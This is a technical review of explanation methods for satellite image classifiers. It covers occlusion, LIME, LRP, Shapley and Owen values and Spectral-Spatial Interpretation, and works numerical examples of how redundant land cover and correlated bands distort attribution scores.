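Occlusion, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) score the input directly, so they avoid Grad-CAM's coarse feature maps, but they have a different problem when one class covers most of a tile. Covering one corner of a wheat field leaves enough evidence to identify the crop, so a method that measures the drop in the model's confidence gives every corner a score near zero. LRP instead divides a fixed total among the pixels, so each pixel of a large class gets a tiny share.

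Klotz and colleagues show how repetitive one DeepGlobe farmland tile is by removing its pixels in order of Grad-CAM score, highest first. The model's output for "agricultural land" was still 0.98 with 10 per cent of the pixels gone, 0.64 with half gone and 0.31 with 90 per cent gone.

### Occlusion windows and class area

Klotz and colleagues warn that a window smaller than the area of a class may not hide enough of it to lower the output. The window size needed depends on how much of the class must be visible for the model to recognise it. Suppose a model recognises a class if at least a quarter of its pixels are visible. If farmland covers 13,000 of a tile's 14,400 pixels, the window has to hide more than 9,750 of them, so it must be 99 pixels wide. It can then shift by only 21 pixels inside the 120-pixel tile, and the map has almost no spatial detail. A compact village of 1,400 pixels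 needs a window only 33 pixels wide. With a 50-pixel window, the occlusion map would show the village and leave the farmland blank, even if the model predicts both with equal confidence.

A window of fixed size in pixels also covers very different amounts of ground depending on the image resolution. Klotz and colleagues used a 50 by 50 pixel window and 15 LIME superpixels on three datasets, including Five Billion Pixels, which contains four-band images from the Chinese Gaofen-2 satellite.

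| Dataset | Pixel size | Tile width | Occlusion window | Average superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 10 m | 1.2 km | 25 ha (17% of the tile) | 9.6 ha |
| DeepGlobe | 0.5 m | 60 m | 0.06 ha (17%) | 0.024 ha |
| Five Billion Pixels | 4 m | 1 km | 4 ha (4%) | 7 ha |

The occlusion window on BigEarthNet can hide several fields at once. A DeepGlobe tile is 60 metres across and may lie entirely inside one field, in which case no window smaller than the tile can hide all the evidence of that field.

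Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested window size on a network that maps floodwater in Sentinel-1 radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. They replaced patches 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide with the mean of the image's background and measured how far the water probability fell in the predicted water outside the patch. Smaller patches gave lower scores, as expected, since the largest covers 1/16 of the image and the smallest 1/4,096. Large patches gave coarse maps, and a patch over a narrow river also covered its banks, so its score combined the effects of hiding both. Judged by eye, superpixels of similar size followed the river better.

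They also sorted the scenes into five groups. Scenes almost full of water had low scores, and scenes with a few tiny spots of water had high ones. This fits the redundancy argument but doesn't test it independently, because four of the seven properties used to group the scenes were statistics of the scores themselves. Water coverage also doesn't fully explain the scores, since water counted as evidence against the water class in the fullest scenes but in favour of it in the next fullest.

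A deletion test suggests that the maps for the fullest scenes were wrong. Removing the top-ranked regions, which were mostly background, barely affected the predicted water at first, and the prediction got much worse only once water regions were removed too. In the next fullest group, the overlap between predicted and true water fell to about 0.3 after 30 per cent of the regions were removed.

### A LIME example with 15 superpixels

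By default, LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, so an altered tile with 15 superpixels keeps seven or eight on average. If that is enough for the model to recognise farmland, almost every altered tile gets the same high output. Klotz and colleagues describe this as an imbalance in which LIME fits its linear formula mostly to positive predictions, the weights become unreliable, and all the superpixels get nearly equal importance.

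Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived a formula that shows how small the weights get. If LIME treats all altered images as equally close to the original, and there are many of them, the weight of superpixel $m$ approaches

$$w_m=2\,\big(E[f_c(x_z)\mid z_m=1]-E[f_c(x_z)]\big)$$

This is twice the difference between the average output when superpixel $m$ is visible and the average output overall.

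Suppose a tile has 15 superpixels of the same crop, and a model outputs 1 for "cropland" if enough of them are visible and 0 otherwise. If any single superpixel is enough, the output is 0 only when all 15 are hidden, which happens once in $2^{15}=32{,}768$ altered tiles. LIME then gives each superpixel a weight of $2/32{,}768$, or 1/16,384. The table compares this model with three others. The sampling error is how much a weight typically varies by chance when LIME uses 1,000 altered tiles, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the output that LIME's linear formula explains.

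| What the model needs to see | Altered tiles with output 0 | Weight of each superpixel | Sampling error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of the 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Any 4 | 1.8% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Any 8 | 50% | 0.209 | 0.018 | 0.66 |
| One particular superpixel | 50% | 1 for that one, 0 for the others | 0 | 1 |

The last row is like a photograph in which the dog's head decides the label, and LIME explains it perfectly. In the first row, a run with 1,000 altered tiles has a 97 per cent chance of never including a completely blank one, and without it every weight is exactly zero. In the second row, the random error is about a third of the weight. The software will still highlight five "most important" superpixels, but a second run will probably highlight a different five.

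Equal weights are correct for 15 identical superpixels, but sampling error becomes a problem when one superpixel matters more than the rest. Suppose one superpixel counts as two under the any-four rule. LIME gives it a weight of 0.028 and the others 0.018. The sampling error is about 0.007, so another superpixel often gets the highest weight.

Klotz and colleagues also blame LIME's regularisation, the penalty that keeps its weights small, and its distance weighting. The penalty is probably a minor factor, since Garreau and Mardaoui argue that it is negligible with 1,000 altered images and about 100 superpixels, and in the example it would shrink the weights by less than 1 per cent. Distance weighting matters more with LIME's standard settings. An altered tile with eight visible superpixels gets a weight of 0.56 and one with three gets 0.09, so the rare tiles in which the class disappears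 count about a sixth as much as ordinary ones. Klotz and colleagues used a much wider kernel, which discounts distant tiles far less, so the imbalance was probably the main cause in their experiments.

Taskin and colleagues suggest SHAP where LIME's linear formula can't capture a model's behaviour. In the first three rows of the table, each superpixel's exact Shapley value is 1/15, or 0.067, because the Shapley formula counts nearly empty tiles heavily. This avoids weights close to zero, but it relies on the altered tiles most likely to be out of distribution.

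### Drawing superpixels on multispectral tiles

LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quickshift, and SLIC is a common alternative. Both group pixels by three colour values and two coordinates. Users of Sentinel-2 images have to choose which bands supply the colours. If they choose red, green and blue, two green fields with red reflectances of 0.04 and 0.05 may merge into one segment, even if their short-wave infrared reflectances are 0.15 and 0.28. A model that separates irrigated from dry crops might rely on that infrared difference.

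When all ten bands are used, near-infrared dominates the outlines because bands B7, B8 and B8A measure nearly the same thing. A difference of 0.10 in each adds up to a distance of 0.17, while the same difference in red alone counts as 0.10. Reducing the bands to a few uncorrelated components before segmenting should help, though this follows from the distance formula and not from a test.

Superpixels can be too small as well as too large. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that fires only if a whole shape is visible. If the shape lies across $p$ superpixels, each gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. If a stadium were split among four superpixels, each would get a weight of about 0.125, compared with about 1 if the stadium fitted inside one. Each additional superpixel halves the weight, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape.

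On farmland, field or parcel boundaries could replace automatic segments, since an analyst can name the resulting units. *LIMEcraft* (2021) similarly lets people draw superpixels by hand, and reports that automatic segmentation did worse than expert-assisted segmentation when features were noisy or partly covered. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found Quickshift the least suitable of the algorithms it compared on biological images. Small, even superpixels worked best for malaria, but according to the paper they would probably do worse where large, uneven areas matter, as they do in most land cover.

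Masking whole parcels has two weaknesses. First, ten separate wheat fields still provide the same evidence ten times, however accurately they are outlined. Second, a parcel's shape can reveal what was in it, and Lindl and colleagues observe that LIME struggles when a superpixel does this. For example, a blanked-out circle in a dry landscape may still look like a field watered by a rotating irrigation arm.

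### Repeated runs and the number of regions

The closest tested analogue to parcels is blocks of text in scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a ResNet-50 that sorts invoices, budgets and forms. They compared colour-based superpixels with boxes drawn around blocks of text and with plain grids. Agreement between runs is the rank correlation of the LIME weights from repeated runs on the same image.

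| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ of LIME's formula | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The plain grid was the most stable, although it ignores the content of the page, so stability seems to depend largely on having few regions. Garreau and Mardaoui's theory supports this. The number of altered images that guarantees a stable result grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, although this is a pessimistic bound. The text boxes did better on both insertion and deletion, but adding a fine grid to them lost most of the advantage.

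The text boxes also exposed a shortcut, an identification code on many of the documents that gives away their category. The text-box version ranked the code first in 15 of 60 images. SLIC ranked it in the top five in only five of those 15, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC could also rank a small, decisive object in an overhead scene, such as a water tank, too low. However, parcel boundaries may help less on farmland than text boxes did on documents, because most of a page is blank and the evidence is in the text, whereas farmland has evidence everywhere.

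Segments from Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation model, have also helped. In *AttributionLab* (2023), LIME passed a controlled faithfulness test at both settings with these segments, but failed at one setting with Quickshift and at the other with the Felzenszwalb algorithm. In *Beyond Pixels* (2024), segments from a foundation model gave steadier weights over eight runs on a photograph of a gorilla than segments from other algorithms did. This evidence comes from ordinary images, and a uniform field has little for any segmentation model to outline.

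Opinions of LIME on satellite scenes have become less favourable. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021), in *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, compared ten methods on the satellite datasets BigEarthNet and SEN12MS and rated LIME among the best, along with occlusion and Grad-CAM. Klotz and colleagues found it unstable. They added slight noise to BigEarthNet tiles and scored the stability of the resulting maps. LIME scored 0.05, a random map 0.60 and the other four methods between 0.71 and 1.00. LIME was also the slowest, taking 28.6 seconds per image against 2.0 for occlusion.

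A user can easily check for these problems by running LIME several times on the same tile and reporting the $R^2$ and how well the runs agree. Low agreement, or an $R^2$ near the 0.11 in the example, is a reason not to interpret the ranking.

### Hiding more of the tile, or hiding similar areas together

The simplest change to LIME is to hide more superpixels. If each of the 15 stays visible with probability one quarter instead of one half, the any-four model outputs 0 for 46 per cent of the altered tiles instead of 1.8 per cent. Each weight rises from 0.022 to 0.24, with a sampling error of 0.02. This proposal is supported only by arithmetic, not by a test on satellite scenes. The altered tiles also consist mostly of replacement values, so the choice of fill matters more.

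Another proposal is to hide all similar-looking areas at once. A user can cluster a tile's pixels by their spectra, into groups such as wheat, forest and water, and remove each cluster as one unit. In the example, all 15 superpixels would form a single group, and removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. With so few groups, exact Shapley values take little compute. The scores show which kind of cover the model relied on, but not which field. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (2020) may be a starting point because it builds a graph over the superpixels before sampling, but a graph of neighbours would not connect distant fields of the same crop. Klotz and colleagues list removal strategies that account for redundancy as future work.

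A more flexible formula can represent redundancy. If either of two superpixels is enough, the output is $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$, where the negative last term accounts for the overlap. LIME has no such term and gives each superpixel 0.5. *A Sensitivity-Based Explainable Method for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2024) uses a formula with a few interactions between features and compares its results with LIME's for a convolutional network on EuroSAT, a collection of Sentinel-2 scenes. A few interactions can capture only part of the redundancy in a uniform tile, because representing 15 interchangeable superpixels exactly takes terms that involve all 15 at once.

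### LRP relevance spread over a large class

LRP needs no altered images, so it has no imbalance. Its scores for a class sum to the output $f_c(x)$, and if the relevance falls mostly inside the $A_c$ pixels that the class covers, the average pixel gets

$$\bar r_c\approx\frac{f_c(x)}{A_c}$$

Suppose farmland covers 13,000 pixels of a tile and urban land 1,400, and both have an output of 6.5. The average farmland pixel gets a relevance of 0.0005 and the average urban pixel 0.0046, about nine times as much. The urban pixels look more important, even though the model relies equally on the evidence for both classes. The same thing happens with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, because they also divide a fixed total.

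Klotz and colleagues show a DeepGlobe tile with nearly equal outputs for farmland and urban land. LRP relevance ranged from 0 to 0.02 for farmland and from 0 to 0.18 for urban land. Dilution would produce a ninefold gap for areas like those in the example, but these are maximum values, so a few pixels with unusually high relevance could also affect it. On a shared colour scale, the strongest farmland pixel would reach only 11 per cent of the maximum, and most of the field would look irrelevant.

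The common remedy is to scale each class's map to its own maximum, which makes both visible but lets one extreme pixel set the scale. If a typical farmland pixel has a relevance of 0.0005 and a single pixel has 0.02, the typical one appears at 2.5 per cent of the scale. Using the 99th percentile of each class as the top of the scale should be more robust. Another option is to correct for area:

$$\tilde r_{jk}=r_{jk}\,\frac{A_c}{f_c(x)}$$

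An average pixel then scores 1 in either class. Both of these proposals are untested, and the second needs a map of where each class lies, which a scene classifier doesn't produce. When such a map exists, adding up the relevance inside each region is safer because it gives 6.5 for both classes without rescaling.

Rescaling a relevance map can't correct relevance in the wrong place. For a tile covered by forest, Klotz and colleagues found that occlusion marked the forest evenly while LRP concentrated relevance on a small area, and they call the LRP map misleading. That judgement assumes that the model used the whole forest, but it may have relied on the small area. The even occlusion map may show only tiny, similar drops in the model's output, exaggerated by the colour scale. Covering the small area and then an equally large area elsewhere would help to show whether the model relied on it,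 provided that the covered area is large enough to change the output.

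## Scoring bands and places together in multispectral images

Occlusion and LIME usually hide all the bands of a patch at once, so their maps show which places mattered but not which bands. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation score every band at every pixel, but users usually add up the scores before looking at them, either over the bands to get a heatmap or over the pixels to rank the bands. Neither sum shows which bands mattered at which places, and the two together often don't either.

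### What a heatmap and a band ranking leave out

Suppose a scene classifier labels a tile "lakeside town" because of green light from the water, near-infrared light from the forest and short-wave infrared light from the buildings. The full set of scores might be:

| Place | Green | Near-infrared | Short-wave infrared | Heatmap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Forest | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
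| Buildings | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Band ranking (sum) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The heatmap puts the forest first and the ranking puts near-infrared first, but neither shows that near-infrared mattered only over the forest. One shortcut is to multiply the heatmap $s$ by the band profile $q$, so that place $g$ and band $b$ get the score

$$A(g,b)=s(g)\,q(b)$$

This is a rank-1 map. Every place has the same band profile, only stronger or weaker. For the lakeside town, with the products scaled to add up to 1.8, it looks like this:

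| Place | Green | Near-infrared | Short-wave infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Forest | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Buildings | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Near-infrared over the water gets a score of 0.30, although the model didn't use it there. Short-wave infrared over the buildings gets the lowest of the nine scores, although it was one of the three pieces of evidence the model used. The closest rank-1 map in the least-squares sense also fails, because it keeps the 0.9 for the forest and sets every other score to zero.

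Adding a band's scores across an image can also cancel them out. If near-infrared raises the output by 0.5 over the forest and lowers it by 0.5 over the lake, its total is zero and it falls to the bottom of the ranking. Averaging over many tiles can cancel scores in the same way, and Höhl and colleagues warn that simple aggregation of local explanations can give erroneous results.

An earlier study of EuroSAT, *Multi-Spectral Band Selection and Spatial Explanations Using XAI Algorithms*, applied SHAP to a vision transformer with 96.86 per cent accuracy. It first scored each band for each class, then identified which patches mattered within each band.

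### What correlated bands do to Shapley values

As the earlier example of near-infrared and the red edge showed, Shapley values can divide credit between identical bands in two ways, depending on how the method fills in missing bands. Marginal sampling fills them in without considering the remaining bands, while conditional sampling draws values that fit those bands.

In this example, a model outputs the value of band 1, and band 2 is an exact copy of band 1. Both bands average 0 over the archive and equal 1 in the pixel being explained.

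| Bands that keep their true values | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Band 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Band 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when band 2 is known and band 1 is missing. Marginal sampling then fills band 1 with values that average 0, whereas conditional sampling fills it with 1, the only value consistent with band 2. A band's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds after the other band. Marginal sampling therefore gives band 1 a score of 1 and band 2 a score of 0, while conditional sampling gives each band 0.5.

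Real bands are not exact copies of each other. If the two bands are jointly normal with equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional scores for this pixel are $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. At the correlation of 0.98 used earlier for near-infrared and the red edge, the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, and at a correlation of 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.25.

Marginal scores therefore show which inputs this particular model uses, and conditional scores show which inputs carry the information behind its output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither is right in general, and they test each on a task that suits it. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the mean in order of their scores, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40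 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes, because the fitted model had picked only some genes from each correlated group.

A second model shows why marginal scores are of limited use for studying crops or sensors rather than one network. It averages bands 1 and 2, which are identical, so its output matches the first model's on every real pixel. Its marginal scores are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, while the conditional scores are the same for both models. Retraining the network can therefore change a marginal band ranking even if every prediction stays the same.

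Conditional scores have the opposite weakness and can give importance to features the model doesn't use. In a mortality model studied by Chen and colleagues, conditional values gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Similarly, a conditional score could credit a short-wave infrared band that the network never receives. Such a score also doesn't show that the task needs the band, which has to be tested by retraining.

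Conditional scores are also much harder to estimate than marginal ones, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes.

### How Spectral-Spatial Interpretation works

Ma and colleagues designed Spectral-Spatial Interpretation (SSI) to score every band at every place. They divide the tile into grid cells and treat each band in each cell as one player. An 8 by 8 grid has 832 players with EuroSAT's 13 bands and 384 with the six bands of their burn-scar images.

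To explain cell $g$, SSI keeps the rest of the tile intact and changes only the bands in that cell. Let $P$ be the set of all players, $S_g$ the players in cell $g$, and $v(S)$ the model's logit when only the players in $S$ keep their true values. The game for one cell is

$$v_g(R)=v\big((P\setminus S_g)\cup R\big)-v(P\setminus S_g),\qquad R\subseteq S_g$$

The score $\phi(g,b)$ is the ordinary Shapley value of band $b$ in this small game. Shapley values add up to the value of the complete game, so the scores in a cell satisfy

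$$\sum_b\phi(g,b)=v(P)-v(P\setminus S_g)$$

The right-hand side is the cell's occlusion score, the drop in the logit when the whole cell is filled with replacement values. SSI is therefore occlusion with each cell's score divided among the bands.

Suppose a burn-scar model has a logit of 4.0 for the intact tile and 3.4 when one cell is replaced, and only the cell's red and short-wave infrared bands affect the logit. Restoring red alone raises the logit to 3.5, and restoring short-wave infrared alone raises it to 3.8. Red then scores $\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.15$ and short-wave infrared scores $\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.45$. The two scores sum to 0.6, the cell's total contribution.

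The missing bands take fixed values, usually the per-band mean. As with marginal sampling, a band the model doesn't use scores exactly zero, but the altered cell can have a spectrum that no surface has.

SSI also inherits occlusion's weakness on land cover that fills the scene. In a tile that is all wheat, every band in every cell may score close to zero. If either of two cells is enough for an output of 1, both score 0. If both cells are necessary, each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2. Ma and colleagues use this second case to prove that no method's scores can both match every cell's occlusion score and always add up to the model's total output. A user can compare the sum of all SSI scores with the change in the logit when the whole tile takes replacement values. A much smaller sum suggests redundancy, and a much larger one suggests that cells depend on one another.

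For the burn-scar images, SSI samples ten random orders of the six bands in each of 64 cells. At seven model runs per order, this takes $64\times10\times7=4{,}480$ runs. Sampling was unnecessary, since exact scores need only the 64 subsets of the six bands in each cell, or $64\times64=4{,}096$ runs counted the same way.

With 13 bands, the scores have to be estimated by sampling, and the size of the error is uncertain. The team calculates with 95 per cent confidence that every sampled EuroSAT score lies within 0.0067 of its exact value. It considers this precise enough because the gaps between methods in deletion area are much larger. But deletion area is a different quantity, and the scores themselves are a more relevant comparison. A band's contribution to its cell varied by at most 0.0093 between orders, so the bound allows an error of up to 72 per cent of that range. The real errors are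 probably smaller, since the bound is a worst case. Running SSI twice with different random orders would show whether the band ranking is stable.

### The Owen value and the surroundings of a cell

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, is a Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It averages each player's contribution only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. In the three-band example from the first section, treating the two infrared bands as a group leaves four of the six orders. Near-infrared scores 0.375, short-wave infrared 0.255 and red 0.15, which again add up to 0.78.

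For an image, each cell's bands can form a group. The Owen value of band $b$ in cell $g$ is then

$$\psi(g,b)=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\;\phi^{T}(g,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of cells, $T$ runs over every set of other cells, and $\phi^T(g,b)$ is the band's Shapley value within its cell when only the cells in $T$ are intact. SSI keeps a single term of this sum, the one in which all the other cells are intact. If either of two wheat cells is enough for an output of 1, the Owen value gives each cell 0.5 where SSI gives 0. The Owen scores also always add up to the whole change in the output, but they describe the band's effect in many damaged versions of the tile that nobody observed.

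KernelSHAP on the same players has no groups, so it also averages over images in which another cell keeps only some of its bands, which can distort the totals for places. Ma and colleagues give an example with two bands in one cell and one band in another. If a model needs all three bands, ordinary Shapley values give the first cell 2/3 of the output. If it needs either of the first cell's bands plus the second cell's band, they give the first cell 1/3, even though hiding whole cells has the same effect on both models. The Owen value gives the first cell 1/2 in both cases.

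Groups can also contain smaller groups, such as an object, its parts and their pixels. *ShapBPT* (2026) credits the Partition Explainer in the SHAP software with introducing this idea for images. According to *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), a hierarchy of 2, 5 and 5 parts reduces the number of evaluations for 50 features from about $2^{50}$ to 4,096.

Ma and colleagues estimated Owen values on the burn-scar images with 200 random orders of all 384 players, which took 76,800 model runs. SSI took 4,480, about 6 per cent as many, mostly because it used ten orders instead of 200. Ten orders of all the players would take 3,840 runs, fewer than SSI. The Owen value needs more orders than SSI for the same precision, because the surroundings as well as the bands vary from one order to the next, but a comparison using one number of orders for each method doesn't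 show how many more.

### Results on EuroSAT and burn scars

Ma and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 on EuroSAT and a small U-Net that maps burn scars. Besides the usual methods, they tested a rank-1 map, made by multiplying a RISE heatmap by one score per band. RISE hides random areas of the image and scores each place by the model's output when that place is visible. The table gives results with per-band mean replacement. Overlap is the intersection over union between the true scar and the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the map.

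| Method | EuroSAT deletion (lower is better) | EuroSAT insertion (higher is better) | Burn-scar deletion | Burn-scar insertion | Burn-scar overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.140 | 0.732 | 0.155 | 0.664 | 0.389 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.210 | 0.662 | 0.216 | 0.629 | 0.270 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.208 | 0.661 | 0.215 | 0.632 | 0.277 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.210 | 0.550 | 0.093 |
| RISE, rank-1 | 0.213 | 0.709 | 0.289 | 0.613 | 0.191 |

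SSI is best in every column. It also beat the Owen estimator on all the burn-scar measures, though sometimes narrowly. For the top 5 per cent of the map, the overlap was 0.311 for SSI (sampling uncertainty 0.012) and 0.299 for the Owen value (0.018), so the gap is about as large as the uncertainty.

KernelSHAP may have done poorly on EuroSAT partly because it had to estimate 832 scores from 3,712 model runs. On a coarser 4 by 4 grid, with 208 scores to estimate, its deletion area was 0.142, against 0.130 for SSI. On burn scars, however, the coarser grid didn't close the gap (0.213 against 0.154).

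The evidence against rank-1 maps is weaker than the lakeside example suggests. The team replaced each method's map with its closest rank-1 map and ran deletion again. SSI's area rose from 0.140 to 0.168 on EuroSAT and from 0.155 to 0.166 on burn scars, but both results were still better than any other method's full map. With deleted values set to zero, the rank-1 burn-scar map was slightly better than the full one (0.118 against 0.120). The RISE map already has rank 1, so the change should not affect it, yet its EuroSAT area moved from 0.213 to 0.197. That shift is more than half the size of SSI's loss on EuroSAT, so part of the loss could be noise. A EuroSAT tile also has a single land-cover label, and one band profile may suit most of it. Tiles that mix water, forest and buildings would be a harder test.

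Another check compares the top-ranked bands with those expected from physics. For burn scars, the team chose red and the two short-wave infrared bands. SSI's top-ranked band was one of these three in 95 per cent of the images, compared with 90 per cent for Integrated Gradients, 85 for KernelSHAP and 70 for RISE. A random choice among the six bands would match half the time. The metric divides the number of matches by the three expected bands, so a single band can't score above 0.333, and SSI's 95 per cent match rate gives a score of 0.317.

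The results are weaker further down the ranking. On average, SSI's top three bands contained 1.8 of the three expected bands, against 1.5 for a random ranking and 1.3 for Integrated Gradients.

The list of expected bands may also be wrong for this purpose. The team left out near-infrared because burned ground reflects less of it. But when the replacement value is the mean, an unusually low near-infrared value can raise the burn logit and get a positive score, as with the lake pixel earlier. If the model uses these low values, a faithful method should rank near-infrared highly, and the metric would count this as a miss. The Normalized Burn Ratio, the index the team used to derive its list, compares near-infrared with short-wave infrared.

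### Whether the deletion test favours SSI

Deletion and SSI both start with the intact image. If each cell had only one band, the player that SSI ranks first would by definition be the one whose removal lowers the output most. But the match is exact only for that first step, because every later removal starts from an image that has already been altered.

SSI can do worse than the Owen value on scenes with redundant regions. Suppose an image contains two identical fields and a farm track. The fields add 10 to the logit whether one or both are present, and the track adds 1. SSI scores each field 0 and the track 1, so deletion removes the track first and the logit goes from 11 to 10, 10 and 0. The Owen value scores each field 5, so deletion removes the fields first and the logit goes from 11 to 11, 1 and 0. As a share of the full output, the deletion area is 0.77 for SSI and 0.53 for the Owen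 value, where lower is better.

The published results still suggest that SSI has some advantage. It beats the best of the four other methods in the table by 0.068 on deletion and 0.023 on insertion for EuroSAT, and by 0.055 and 0.032 for burn scars. The lead is smaller on insertion, which starts from an image of replacement values, where SSI's assumption of intact surroundings fits worst. However, insertion restored whole cells with all their bands, so it tested SSI's heatmap but not its band scores.

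ROAD, a test designed to reduce the artifacts that removal creates, covers part of this gap. The team ran it on burn scars, removing single bands within cells. Removing the most relevant players first gave an area of 0.114 for SSI and 0.132 for Integrated Gradients. SSI's lead was 0.017, compared with 0.062 in the ordinary deletion test, so part of its lead there may come from using the same replacement values for the scores and the test. Removing the least relevant players first leaves mostly replaced images towards the end, as insertion does at the start. On this test, where higher is better, SSI scored 0.657, the Owen value 0.629 and Integrated Gradients 0.623. The match between method and metric probably inflates SSI's lead but doesn't account for all of it.

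The overlap with burn scars has a similar limitation. The explained output was the burn logit averaged over the true scar, so cells inside the scar affected it directly, and a map can overlap well with the scar for that reason alone.

### Scoring groups of bands and whole sensors

Treating correlated bands as one player removes the need to divide credit between them. In the two-band example, the pair scores 1 with either kind of sampling. *Fusion and Grouping Strategies in Deep Learning for Local Climate Zone Classification* (2026) sorts ten multispectral bands by correlation into four groups: visible colours, vegetation-related bands, near-infrared and short-wave infrared. It uses the groups to design the branches of a network, but they could also serve as players. With four groups, exact SSI scores on an 8 by 8 grid would take 1,024 model runs, compared with 65,536 for ten separate bands.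 Ma and colleagues suggest grouping for hyperspectral images, where it matters more because there are hundreds of bands.

Scores for groups of bands still depend on how the network combines those groups. In *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023) compared networks that classify aircraft from red, green, blue and near-infrared images. They replaced each image's near-infrared channel with that of another, randomly chosen image and measured the relative loss of accuracy, then did the same for the three colour channels together. All the networks were between 91.8 and 92.5 per cent accurate, but those that stacked the four channels at the input relied more on colour, while those that processed colour and near-infrared in separate branches relied more on near-infrared.

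The team's explanation is that colour supplies three of the four input channels in the first design but only half of the features in the second. Their segmentation networks didn't fit this explanation. Both designs relied more on colour in segmentation, and the one with separate branches did so more strongly, though the team trained only one network of each kind.

Two methods can also disagree about a whole sensor in the same network. Najjar, Pathak and colleagues (2025) combined satellite images with weather, elevation and soil data in *Intrinsic Explainability of Multimodal Learning for Crop Yield Prediction*. On average, Shapley sampling attributed 89.5 per cent of the prediction to the satellite images, while the team's own method, Weighted Modality Activation, attributed 29.4 per cent. The team calls for quantitative tests of which method is more reliable.

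*Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the context can matter at this level. The researchers predicted flood depth from weather records, a terrain model and AlphaEarth embeddings. They measured the average error with every combination of these inputs and computed Shapley values for the reduction in error, rather than for a single prediction.

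| Inputs | Average error in depth (m) |
|---|---|
| None (constant prediction) | 0.416 |
| Terrain | 0.431 |
| Embeddings | 0.410 |
| Terrain and embeddings | 0.423 |
| Weather | 0.310 |
| Weather and terrain | 0.269 |
| Weather and embeddings | 0.270 |
| All three | 0.257 |

Weather gets 88 per cent of the credit for reducing the error, the embeddings 9 per cent and terrain 3 per cent. Terrain's share is only 0.004 metres because the Shapley value also averages over cases without weather data, where adding terrain increases the error. Most flood sites appear in the data a second time in dry weather, with the same terrain and embeddings, so the model can tell the two apart only from the weather data. Adding terrain to a model that has only weather data cuts the error by 0.041 metres. Adding it after both weather and embeddings, the comparison SSI would make, cuts the error by 0.013 metres,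 because the AlphaEarth encoder uses the same elevation data and its embeddings can partly replace the terrain model.

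## Scoring hundreds of bands in hyperspectral images

Ma and colleagues tested SSI on at most 13 bands. With 204 bands, an 8 by 8 grid has 13,056 players, one for each band in each cell, and sampling ten random band orders per cell would take 131,200 model runs. Hyperspectral studies therefore often score each band over the whole input instead of separately in each cell.

Much of the evidence comes from two airborne scenes. Pavia University shows an Italian campus in 103 bands between 430 and 860 nanometres, with 1.3-metre pixels and nine land-cover classes. Salinas shows Californian farmland in 204 bands between 400 and 2,500 nanometres, with 3.7-metre pixels and 16 classes.

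### What changes with 100 or more adjoining bands

Computing exact Shapley values over whole bands requires evaluating about $10^{31}$ coalitions for Pavia University and $10^{61}$ for Salinas, so any practical method has to sample coalitions, group the bands or use the network's gradients.

Neighbouring bands are often nearly identical. If ten adjoining bands are identical and any one of them raises a model's output from 1 to 3, removing one band at a time changes nothing, so each scores 0. Shapley values split the gain of 2 evenly, so each scores 0.2. An isolated band that adds 0.5 would then rank first, although the ten together add four times as much.

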